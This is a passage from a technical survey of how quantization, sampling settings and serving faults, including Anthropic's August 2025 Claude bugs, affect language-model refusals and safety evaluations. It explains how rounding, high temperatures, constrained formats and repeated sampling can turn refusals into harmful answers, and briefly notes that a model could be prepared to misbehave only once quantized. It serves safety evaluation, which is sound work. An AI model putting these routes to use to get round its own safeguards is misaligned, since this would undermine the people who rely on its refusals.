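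In these tests the model chooses from a short list, but to measure refusals, someone has to decide whether the model's written reply counts as a refusal.

### Quantized weights and refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a quantized model that still writes well can be assumed to be still safe. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of at most about 7 billion parameters. It scored quality automatically with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a reply with a reference answer, and with a measure of coherence. The safety tests included AdvBench, a set of bluntly worded harmful requests. Kadadekar counted a combination as a hidden danger if quality fell by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10.

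Nine of the 51 qualified, and a tenth narrowly missed because its quality fell by 2.12 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models in the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ formats. The worst was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Mistral-7B in GPTQ refused 12 points less often, but its BERTScore fell by only 0.3. The GGUF files did much better. At Q5_K_M and above, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points, based on the judge's labels.

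Discarding three quarters of its bits is unlikely to have improved a small model's writing by 8.5 points. BERTScore probably rewarded something else in those replies, so part of the gap between quality and safety may come from a poor measure of quality. The shortcut still fails for any operator who relies on such measures. The evidence for the loss of refusals is stronger. A second judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9%, and all ten cases remained under the new labels. Kadadekar also built a screen that needs little computation, based on changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten cases, but its thresholds come from the same models and would need recalibration elsewhere.

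In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared how quantization affects different kinds of safety behaviour. They ran 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks through Qwen3-4B in BF16 and in three quantized versions, and used another language model to judge the responses.

| Share of prompts | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with a deceptive request (DeceptionBench) | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
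| Fulfilled an unsafe request (SORRY-Bench) | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| Followed an explicit instruction (InFoBench) | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |

At INT4, the model's compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points, although it followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before. AWQ, also a 4-bit format, made it slightly safer on SORRY-Bench. With 300 prompts, these differences are uncertain. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the INT4 change is about 3 to 19 points on DeceptionBench and −2 to 10 on SORRY-Bench, so only the DeceptionBench increase is clearly more than chance. A larger comparison in the paper, on 426 SORRY-Bench requests with another judge, also found an increase, with 44.1% of requests fulfilled at INT4 against 35.9% in BF16. But the unquantized model's rate was 14.7% with the first judge and 35.9% with the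 second, a bigger difference than quantization made.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, appeared to fare much worse. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at INT4, but 42% of its INT4 replies were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3% in BF16. It is unclear how much of the rise was usable harmful help.

The largest increases in harmful answers come from quantization methods that train the model further. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) applied four quantization methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and measured how often each model answered harmful requests. Unquantized Llama answered 0.3% of them. Three of the methods fine-tune the model, and the researchers used ten examples for this. The 4-bit models answered 16.9% to 42.3% of the requests when the examples were harmless, and 52.9% to 85.3% when they were openly harmful.

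These results are better evidence about fine-tuning than about rounding. The 8-bit versions did nearly as badly, at 15.1% to 41.7% with harmless examples, even though their rounding is far finer. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, whose study comes next, connect such results with earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. AWQ was the only method without fine-tuning. Its 4-bit Llama answered 42.4% of requests under sampling settings chosen to provoke failures. The unquantized model answered 29.8% under a comparable setting, so the fair estimate of AWQ's effect is 12.6 points, rather than the 42 points a comparison with 0.3% would give.

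Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compared five quantization methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In English, the changes were mostly small. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, AWQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies from 83.3% to 80.6% and slightly raised the shares of the other two models. The losses were larger in Korean and Arabic. With GPTQ, Llama's share fell from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic, and Qwen-2.5-7B's fell by 7 and 9 points. Some of the replies no longer counted as safe may have been nonsense rather than harmful help, because the judge put invalid replies in a separate category. FP8 and LLM.int8(), the two dynamic 8-bit methods, generally stayed closest to the original. An operator who tests a quantized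 model only in English could miss most of the loss in safety.

### Quantized caches, and flips that totals hide

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and quantized only the cache, in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding and compared replies prompt by prompt. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into answers:

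conditional flip rate = (prompts refused at 16 bits and answered at b bits) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, a 4-bit cache gave these results for eight of the models:

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, 4-bit cache | Original refusals that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 1.4% |
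| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.5% | 18.1% | 85.5% |

Quantizing the cache to 4 bits changed whether Mistral-7B refused or answered 39 of the 320 prompts, although its refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, which many testers would dismiss as noise. With the original cache, it refused 114 prompts. At 4 bits, it answered 23 of those and refused 16 that it had previously answered, leaving 107 refusals. Mixtral refused slightly more often after quantization, but it also answered about one in six of the requests it had previously refused.

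If A prompts go from refused to answered and B go from answered to refused, the refusal rate over N prompts changes by (B − A)/N, while the flip rate is (A + B)/N. Comparing the refusal rates before and after gives only the difference between A and B. For Mistral, totals of 114 and 107 refusals could result from anywhere between 7 and 221 changed prompts, and narrowing that range requires a paired test.

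If all the prompts are equally dangerous, a quantized model that stops refusing 23 of them and starts refusing 16 others is about as safe on average as before. But developers often check particular prompts that caused trouble in the past, and they can't assume that the quantized model still refuses them. The newly answered requests might also be more dangerous than the newly refused ones, which a refusal rate wouldn't show.

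Scoring errors could inflate flip rates, as they did in the batching studies. Xu and colleagues had people label 200 replies without telling them which configuration had produced each one. When the AdvBench flip rates were recalculated from the human labels, none changed by more than 2 percentage points. Mistral's rose from 15.2% to 15.5%.

The experiments mostly simulated quantization inside a 16-bit program, but the researchers also ran vLLM with its own FP8 cache on an ordinary Nvidia card. Out of 99 requests that Qwen-2.5-7B had refused, it answered 7 with an E4M3 cache and 30 with E5M2. Simulated uniform 8-bit quantization had flipped only 0.2%. Knowing only that a cache is 8-bit is therefore not enough to tell whether a safety result still applies. However, Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile of the eleven models, and the test had only 100 prompts.

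### Why quality can hold while refusals move

Part of the explanation is how quality scores work. Perplexity, a common one, measures how well a model predicts existing text, and is lower for better predictions. For a text of N tokens with probabilities pₜ it is

exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ)

so every token has the same weight. Suppose quantization halves the probability of one token out of 300 and changes nothing else. Perplexity rises by a factor of 2^(1/300), or 0.23%. If that token was the "Sorry" that opens a refusal, the reply might change completely. In practice the measurement is even less sensitive to refusals, because testers usually take the text from sources such as Wikipedia, which contains none.

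The logit gap from the previous section is another part of the explanation, because quantization also shifts the logits and can overturn narrow leads. There is good evidence for this in multiple-choice tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that answers change mostly where the top two options are close. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites similar work in which 4-bit quantization lowered confidence mainly where the original model's confidence was already low. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, another group found that quantization shrinks logit leads roughly in proportion to their size, and used the shrinkage to predict flip rates in 16 models to within about a point.

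If refusals work the same way, they should flip more often where the model is less inclined to refuse. Results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check. All eleven models refused the blunt requests in AdvBench more readily than the requests in HarmBench. With a 4-bit cache, ten of the eleven lost a larger share of their refusals on HarmBench. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals on AdvBench and 5.3% on HarmBench, while DeepSeek-7B lost 3.7% and 13.3%. Narrow leads would produce this pattern, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways and nobody measured the leads.

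Refusal seems to depend on a few directions in the model's activations, and Xu and colleagues propose that the same noise distorts these directions more if they carry little of the total signal. They write the signal-to-noise ratio for safety as α times the ratio for the whole representation, where α is the average signal strength per dimension in the safety directions divided by the average across the whole representation. Their derivation shows that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would make refusals 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable, which would account for the results, but it doesn't establish that models have such a value.

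The experiments show that the damage can come from very few layers. Quantizing the cache of just the first of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of refusals. In the 4-bit test on AdvBench, keeping the first two layers in 16 bits cut the flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9%. But Qwen is a weak example of hidden damage, because any routine check would have caught the failure. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and its pass rate on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. The safety scores are also hard to reconcile, since the same 4-bit configuration supposedly refused 97.2% of harmless prompts but only 10% of AdvBench's harmful ones. Mistral-7B is a better example, because its perplexity rose by only 3% while 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals flipped.

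Kadadekar examined the internals of models with quantized weights and found less support for a simple geometric account. In 17 versions of the models, the direction associated with refusal barely moved. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 even where refusals had collapsed. Neurons associated with safety absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that stayed safe. Changes in uncertainty about the first token also did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the harmless ones, which is some evidence against the logit-gap explanation, at least in its simplest form. The sample of 17 versions is small, and the probes may have been too crude.

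A quantized model may recognise that a request is dangerous and answer it anyway. The text of a harmful reply doesn't show whether the model missed the danger or recognised it and failed to refuse, so *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal state before it writes the first token. Quality scores can miss a change in refusals because they average over many outputs, and because a small shift can flip a refusal that was only narrowly favoured. But no internal measurement yet reliably predicts which quantized models will stop refusing.

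### Why some studies find no harm

Several researchers have concluded that moderate quantization is harmless or protective. In the literature that Al Hakim and colleagues review, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that moderate quantization may improve resistance to jailbreaks, while heavier quantization weakens it. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found quantized models more robust to attacks designed on another model but less robust to direct attacks. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2024), who found cases where 4-bit models were at least as trustworthy as the originals. Agnihotri and colleagues saw fewer requests fulfilled with AWQ, which is consistent with this view.

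Quantization could plausibly make a model safer, because an attack tuned to the model's exact numbers may stop working once those numbers change. In other cases, a higher refusal rate looks like extra caution but reflects a worse ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. But its refusal rate on harmless prompts in another test rose from 7.6% to 30.4%, and it answered 12% of the HarmBench prompts it had originally refused.

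Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what each group tested, including model size. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), also in that review, found larger models more consistent across quantization methods. In the cache experiments, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model lost 1.4% of its HarmBench refusals, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 85.5%. But larger models don't always do better, since Gemma with 9 billion parameters outperformed Yi with 34 billion. The largest model in any of these experiments has 72 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in the largest commercial systems.

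The method can matter more than the number of bits. Kadadekar's Q4_K_M files and GPTQ models both use about 4 bits per weight, but the largest change in judged refusals was 2.7 points for the Q4_K_M files and 51 points for the GPTQ models. Methods that add fine-tuning form a separate category, because they can erase refusals at 8 bits as well as at 4.

Judges disagree most about damaged or unusual replies. One 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, broke Gemma-7B so badly that it wrote only invalid or irrelevant text, which the classifiers on two benchmarks scored as a 100% success rate for harmful requests. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded the result. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the classifier was more reliable. The researchers discarded about 70% of a small Qwen model's cache instead of rounding it. A keyword search for phrases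 such as "I cannot" showed refusals falling from 98.0% to 80.5%, but a trained classifier put them at 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A person who read 56 replies on which the two differed sided with the classifier 53 times, because the model was still refusing in other words. When the researchers repeated the test with 4-bit weights, the classifier counted 99.5% refusals with the full cache, so quantizing the weights alone did no visible harm on those 200 prompts.

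Language explains some of the remaining difference, because most of the earlier tests were in English, where Al Hakim and colleagues also found little change. Given these results, a large loss of refusals is unlikely with plain 8-bit weights, quite possible at 4 bits, depending on the model and the method, and common below 4 bits. There are exceptions, such as Qwen's E5M2 cache, so an operator still has to test its own combination of model and quantization method.

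### Repairs

Xu and colleagues reduced flips by giving each group of 64 cache channels its own scale, which used about 3% more cache memory. At 2 bits, this cut Gemma-2-9B's flip rate on AdvBench from 92% to 2.7%. At 4 bits, it only halved Mistral's, from 15.2% to 7.3%. To choose a repair, they quantized the most sensitive layer twice, once with a single scale and once with a scale per channel, and counted the flips the finer version avoided. The test identified a helpful repair for all nine main models, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the repair will help. For DeepSeek-7B, the finer version avoided 87.5% of flips in the test, but a production quantizer with per-channel scales for the keys recovered only 22.1% at 2 bits.

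Al Hakim and colleagues protect individual weights. They score each weight by how strongly it affects a safety loss minus how strongly it affects general performance, add a similar score for fairness, then keep the top 60% in 16 bits and reduce the rest to 4. This averages 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks by only 30%, although they also report gains on some tests with 20% protected. The protected Llama gave safe replies to 66.1% of the Korean requests, compared with 9.6% under ordinary AWQ and 15.2% before quantization. Preserving the original weights cannot explain a result so far above the original model's, so the procedure must have changed the model's behaviour in some other way, which also needs testing.

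Other repairs add training or tuning. Chen and colleagues retrain a small set of safety-critical weights to match the behaviour of the unquantized model. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a quantization step that restores refusals lost in earlier fine-tuning. The step takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. The quantized model can then be safer than the 16-bit model it came from, and an evaluation of the 16-bit version would underestimate the quantized model's safety.

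Conversely, someone can prepare a model so that only its quantized version misbehaves. A full-precision evaluation cannot rule this out, because it never runs the rounded weights that produce the behaviour.

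## Choosing the next token: sampling settings and the Claude faults of August 2025

Batching and quantization change a model's logits, but the sampling settings can change how often the model refuses even if the logits stay the same. In August 2025, a bug in the sampling code and two other faults degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the problem.

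### One harmful request under different settings

Suppose a user sends a harmful request and the reply can start with only one of five words. "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "No" begin refusals, while "Sure" and "Here" begin harmful help. The table gives the probability of each word at a temperature of 1, and then with one setting changed at a time.

| Opening | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k of 4 | Top-p of 0.95 | Only "No" or "Here" allowed |
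|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 80% | 97.4% | 52.4% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 0 |
| "Unfortunately" | 12% | 2.2% | 20.3% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 0 |
| "No" | 5% | 0.4% | 13.1% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 83.3% |
| "Sure" | 2% | 0.06% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| "Here" | 1% | 0.02% | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Either harmful opening | 3% | 0.08% | 14.2% | 2.0% | 0 | 16.7% |

Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ratio between a harmful and a safe token therefore becomes

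p_harmful(T) / p_safe(T) = (p_harmful / p_safe)^(1/T)

where the probabilities on the right are those at a temperature of 1. The rarer the harmful token, the more this matters. If it is 10,000 times less likely than the refusal at a temperature of 1, it is only 100 times less likely at 2, but 100 million times less likely at 0.5.

A top-k of 4 removes only "Here". A top-p of 0.95 removes both harmful openings, because the first two tokens add up to 92% and the third brings the total to 97%. These filters keep likely tokens, whether or not they are safe. If "Sure" had a probability of 96%, the same top-p would remove every refusal. A reply that opens safely can also turn harmful later, since the model samples again at every token.

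Constrained decoding keeps the output in a required format. vLLM does this with a list of allowed tokens, which it applies before the repetition penalties. In the last column of the table, the format permits only "No" and "Here", so the chance of a harmful opening rises from 3% to 16.7%. If it permitted only "Sure" and "Here", the model could not open with a refusal. A JSON format usually leaves room to refuse inside a text field, but a format that accepts only a number or a choice from a list may not. The code that enforces the format can also fail, as it did in an OpenAI bug covered in the next section.

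Two serving programs can produce different probabilities from identical settings if they apply the settings in a different order. By default, llama.cpp's server applies top-k and top-p first and temperature last, according to its Debian manual page, *llama-server*. The engine described in *Sampling parameters* applies temperature first. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.95, applying top-p first removes "Sure" and "Here" before the temperature can make them more likely, so the chance of a harmful opening is zero. If temperature is applied first, the four most likely openings add up to only 94.1%, so top-p keeps all five and the chance is 14.2%. A tester who records the settings but not the program could miss this difference.

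Defaults matter too, because many callers never set their own values. llama.cpp defaults to a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95.

### Refusals at different temperatures and seeds

Sampling settings can undo a model's refusals. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing settings such as the temperature was enough to make aligned open models produce substantially more harmful replies (cited in Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*).

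High temperatures used to make models write nonsense, which partly limited the harm they could do. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of replies as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% at 2. Newer filters adapt to how spread out the probabilities are and keep the text coherent, which makes high temperatures practical and the loss of refusals more serious.

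Howard and colleagues tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, using sampling settings that kept the output coherent. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten replies from that model. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still refusals, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. At a temperature of 1, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not all of these replies were dangerous.

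The change happens early in the reply. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening.

Howard and colleagues use this regularity in their remedy. The server first decodes a few tokens greedily. If they look like the start of a refusal, it finishes the reply greedily and returns it. Otherwise, it discards them and samples normally. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical latency of other replies. It cannot help with prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding. It also depends on the greedy tokens being the same each time, and the rounding effects described earlier can change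 them.

*The Instability of Safety* tested more ordinary temperatures. It ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this variation comes from the labelling. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average share of such prompts from 24.9% to 11.4%, and the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

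The unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases. In a closer study of Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt was classed as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The categories are rough because they came from keyword matching, but they suggest that the overall flip rate is a poor guide to how consistently the model responds to the most dangerous requests.

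Higher temperatures don't always make a model less safe on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated about 90 prompts many times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Three models' failure rates barely changed, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at a temperature of 0 were gibberish, which the paper counts as a failure, so the fall probably has little to do with harmful help. In *The Instability of Safety*, full compliance was also lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, though the paper suggests that less coherent replies may be the reason. A flat average can also hide prompts that have become less predictable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do with quantization.

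The danger from sampling is clearest when someone can try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts is 63%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen, so two models with the same greedy score can differ under repeated attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

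These shares are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged just one reply in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful reply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged prompts for 50 harmful goals 100 times each and found that different scoring methods gave sharply different success rates, partly because some rewarded incoherent text that contained words from the request. On manual inspection, about 42% of the goals had at least one success. That is still far above the rate for single replies, so repeated sampling does uncover harmful answers, but the exact figures should be treated with caution.

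Sampling thousands of replies to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model that they have steered towards harmful replies, and then correct for the steering. If p(x) is the probability of reply x under the real model, q(x) its probability under the steered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

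This method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester with only an API cannot use it.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends testing safety at every generation setting available to users. Testing every combination is impractical, but a developer can test the defaults and the most permissive values it lets users choose.

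### Three overlapping faults in Claude

All of these studies assume that the sampler does what its settings specify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case in which it didn't. The company serves Claude on three kinds of accelerator (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all three. In early August 2025, users began to complain of worse replies. The complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August.

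The earliest fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens, and from August 5 some ordinary requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 caused more short requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The fault was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

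Routing was also "sticky", which means that follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had handled the first one, so the bad replies were concentrated in fewer conversations. Suppose 0.8% of requests go wrong and each conversation has 20 messages. If the router chose a server afresh for each message, about 15% of conversations would contain a bad reply, usually just one. With perfectly sticky routing, 0.8% of conversations would consist entirely of bad replies and the rest would have none. The overall error rate would be the same in both cases. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished extending it to its own services and Vertex AI by September 16, when the rollout on Bedrock was still under way.

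On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the given context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

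### How the most likely token disappeared

The remaining fault was in the sampler, and it began with an older problem. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround for that case.

They later traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats. Claude computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handles such lists works natively in FP32. For speed, XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, therefore converts some operations to FP32 by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same top token ran at different precisions.

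A simplified example shows how this can remove a token. PyTorch's *precision tutorial* uses the number 1.00390625, which FP32 can represent exactly but BF16 rounds to 1. Suppose one operation finds the highest score in FP32 and gets 1.00390625, while another holds the same token's score in BF16 as 1. If the sampler keeps only tokens that score at least as high as the maximum, it removes the top token because 1 is less than 1.00390625.

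Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and better handle tokens near the top-p limit. It deployed the rewrite on August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates) and removed the December workaround because it believed it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug in the approximate top-k operation.

To apply top-p, the sampler has to rank tokens by probability. Claude is spread over tens of chips or more, so an exact ranking requires coordinating data between them, and an approximate one is faster. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) explains the method that JAX, a Google library for numerical programs, uses on TPUs. It divides the list into buckets, keeps the largest item in each, and sorts only those. A top item is lost if a larger one shares its bucket. For example, if the top two openings in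 the earlier table, "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", fall in one bucket and the rest fall in another, a search for the top two returns "Sorry" and "No". The default target in JAX is to recover 95% of the true top items.

This kind of error should be harmless for sampling because it mostly affects less likely tokens. The most likely token is always the largest in its bucket, so a working version of the operation cannot drop it. With the compiler bug, however, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could drop even the most likely token.

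Engineers struggled to isolate the bug because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually wrote a small program that triggered the bug on a TPU but gave correct results on a CPU.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after complaints that fitted the pattern, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug on that model. While investigating, engineers found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow and switched to it. They also moved some operations to FP32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The fix slightly changed which tokens pass the top-p limit, and Anthropic said that in rare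 cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

In principle, a fault like this could weaken refusals. If the sampler lost "Sorry" from the table at a temperature of 1, the other four openings would share its 80%, and the chance of a harmful opening would rise from 3% to 15%. At a temperature of zero, it would pick "Unfortunately" and still refuse. Anthropic reported degraded quality but gave no measurements of refusals or harmful output during the faults, so the postmortem doesn't show whether Claude became less safe. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so it might also still refuse after a wrong token.

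### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks. Engineers also tried the model themselves, and changes went to a small "canary" group of users first. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not capture the problems users were reporting. Claude could also recover from single errors, which kept its scores up.

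Noise alone could hide a small fault. Suppose a tester had sent 500 harmful prompts through the live service while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers. About four of the prompts would have reached those servers. Even if all four had changed from refused to answered, the refusal rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the test's standard error of 1.3 points at a refusal rate of 90%. A test that bypassed the live router would have missed the fault.

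Anthropic did not say specifically why the canary releases failed to catch the faults. The routing error was small until the load balancing change of August 29, so an earlier check would have detected little of it. The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which a small group of users might not produce.

User reports were the better signal but hard to interpret. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made examples harder to find. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, because it seemed routine.

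Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the system from broken ones, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who objected that this relied on yet more evaluations and that unit tests seemed to be missing. A unit test checks one piece of code directly, in this case by comparing the output of approximate top-k with an exact ranking. His criticism is fair for the top-k bug, because the correct answer is known and no judge is needed. But a unit test would have had to use the right batch size and surrounding operations to catch that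 bug, and it would not have caught the routing error, so unit tests could not replace evaluations of the live service.

Evaluations again missed a problem in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and reports that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added a system instruction to keep replies short. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 and now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude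 Code's system prompt. It also gives changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial period and releases them gradually.

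## Routing, cached state and mixed hardware: faults between the request and the model

A user chooses a model by name, but the name doesn't determine which chip, software version or copy of the weights handles the request. Even a well-configured server can give the model the wrong context, because its software may drop part of the conversation or read another user's cached data. Several companies have published accounts of such faults. Nearly all concern coding quality or garbled text, and they contain almost nothing about refusals.

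### One name, many configurations

The Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download the weights of its GLM-5 family of models. Nvidia's deployment guide *GLM-5.3/5.2* pairs B200 chips with the 4-bit NVFP4 format and up to 500,000 tokens of context, and the older H200 with FP8 and up to 250,000 tokens. An operator with both chips could therefore offer two number formats and two context limits under one model name. SGLang's *GLM-5.1* lists seven Nvidia and AMD chips that can run an earlier version.

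Some software faults appear only on certain chips. In May 2026 an SGLang update fixed garbled text from the DeepSeek V4-Pro model on B200 and B300 chips, according to Backlist's *SGLang v0.5.12.post1 is live* (2026). Someone who tested the model on other hardware might never have seen the problem.

Two copies of a model's weights, stored at different precisions, can work on the same reply. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company, which serves open models from its own data centres, runs GLM 5.2. One group of machines processes the prompt (prefill) with FP8 weights, and another writes the reply (decode) with 4-bit weights, because each format is faster for its phase. Since prefill normally produces the first token, the "Sorry" that opens a refusal could come from one copy and the rest of the sentence from the other. Cloudflare also quantizes the KV cache on the decode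 machines for Kimi K2.6. It found that none of this moved its benchmark scores by more than a point, but the benchmarks cover maths, knowledge and tool use. They don't test refusals, which can change while such scores hold steady.

Operators may also have good reasons to test one configuration and serve another. SGLang's documentation describes an optional setting that speeds up GLM-5.1 but reduces its accuracy a little, and recommends leaving the setting off for rigorous accuracy evaluations.

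A company's chat product and its API can differ too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini product lines with the closest model each company sells through its API, and found that the API scores did not reliably carry over to the chat systems. The matching was approximate because companies generally don't reveal which version of a model produced a given chat reply, so some of the differences may come from different weights.

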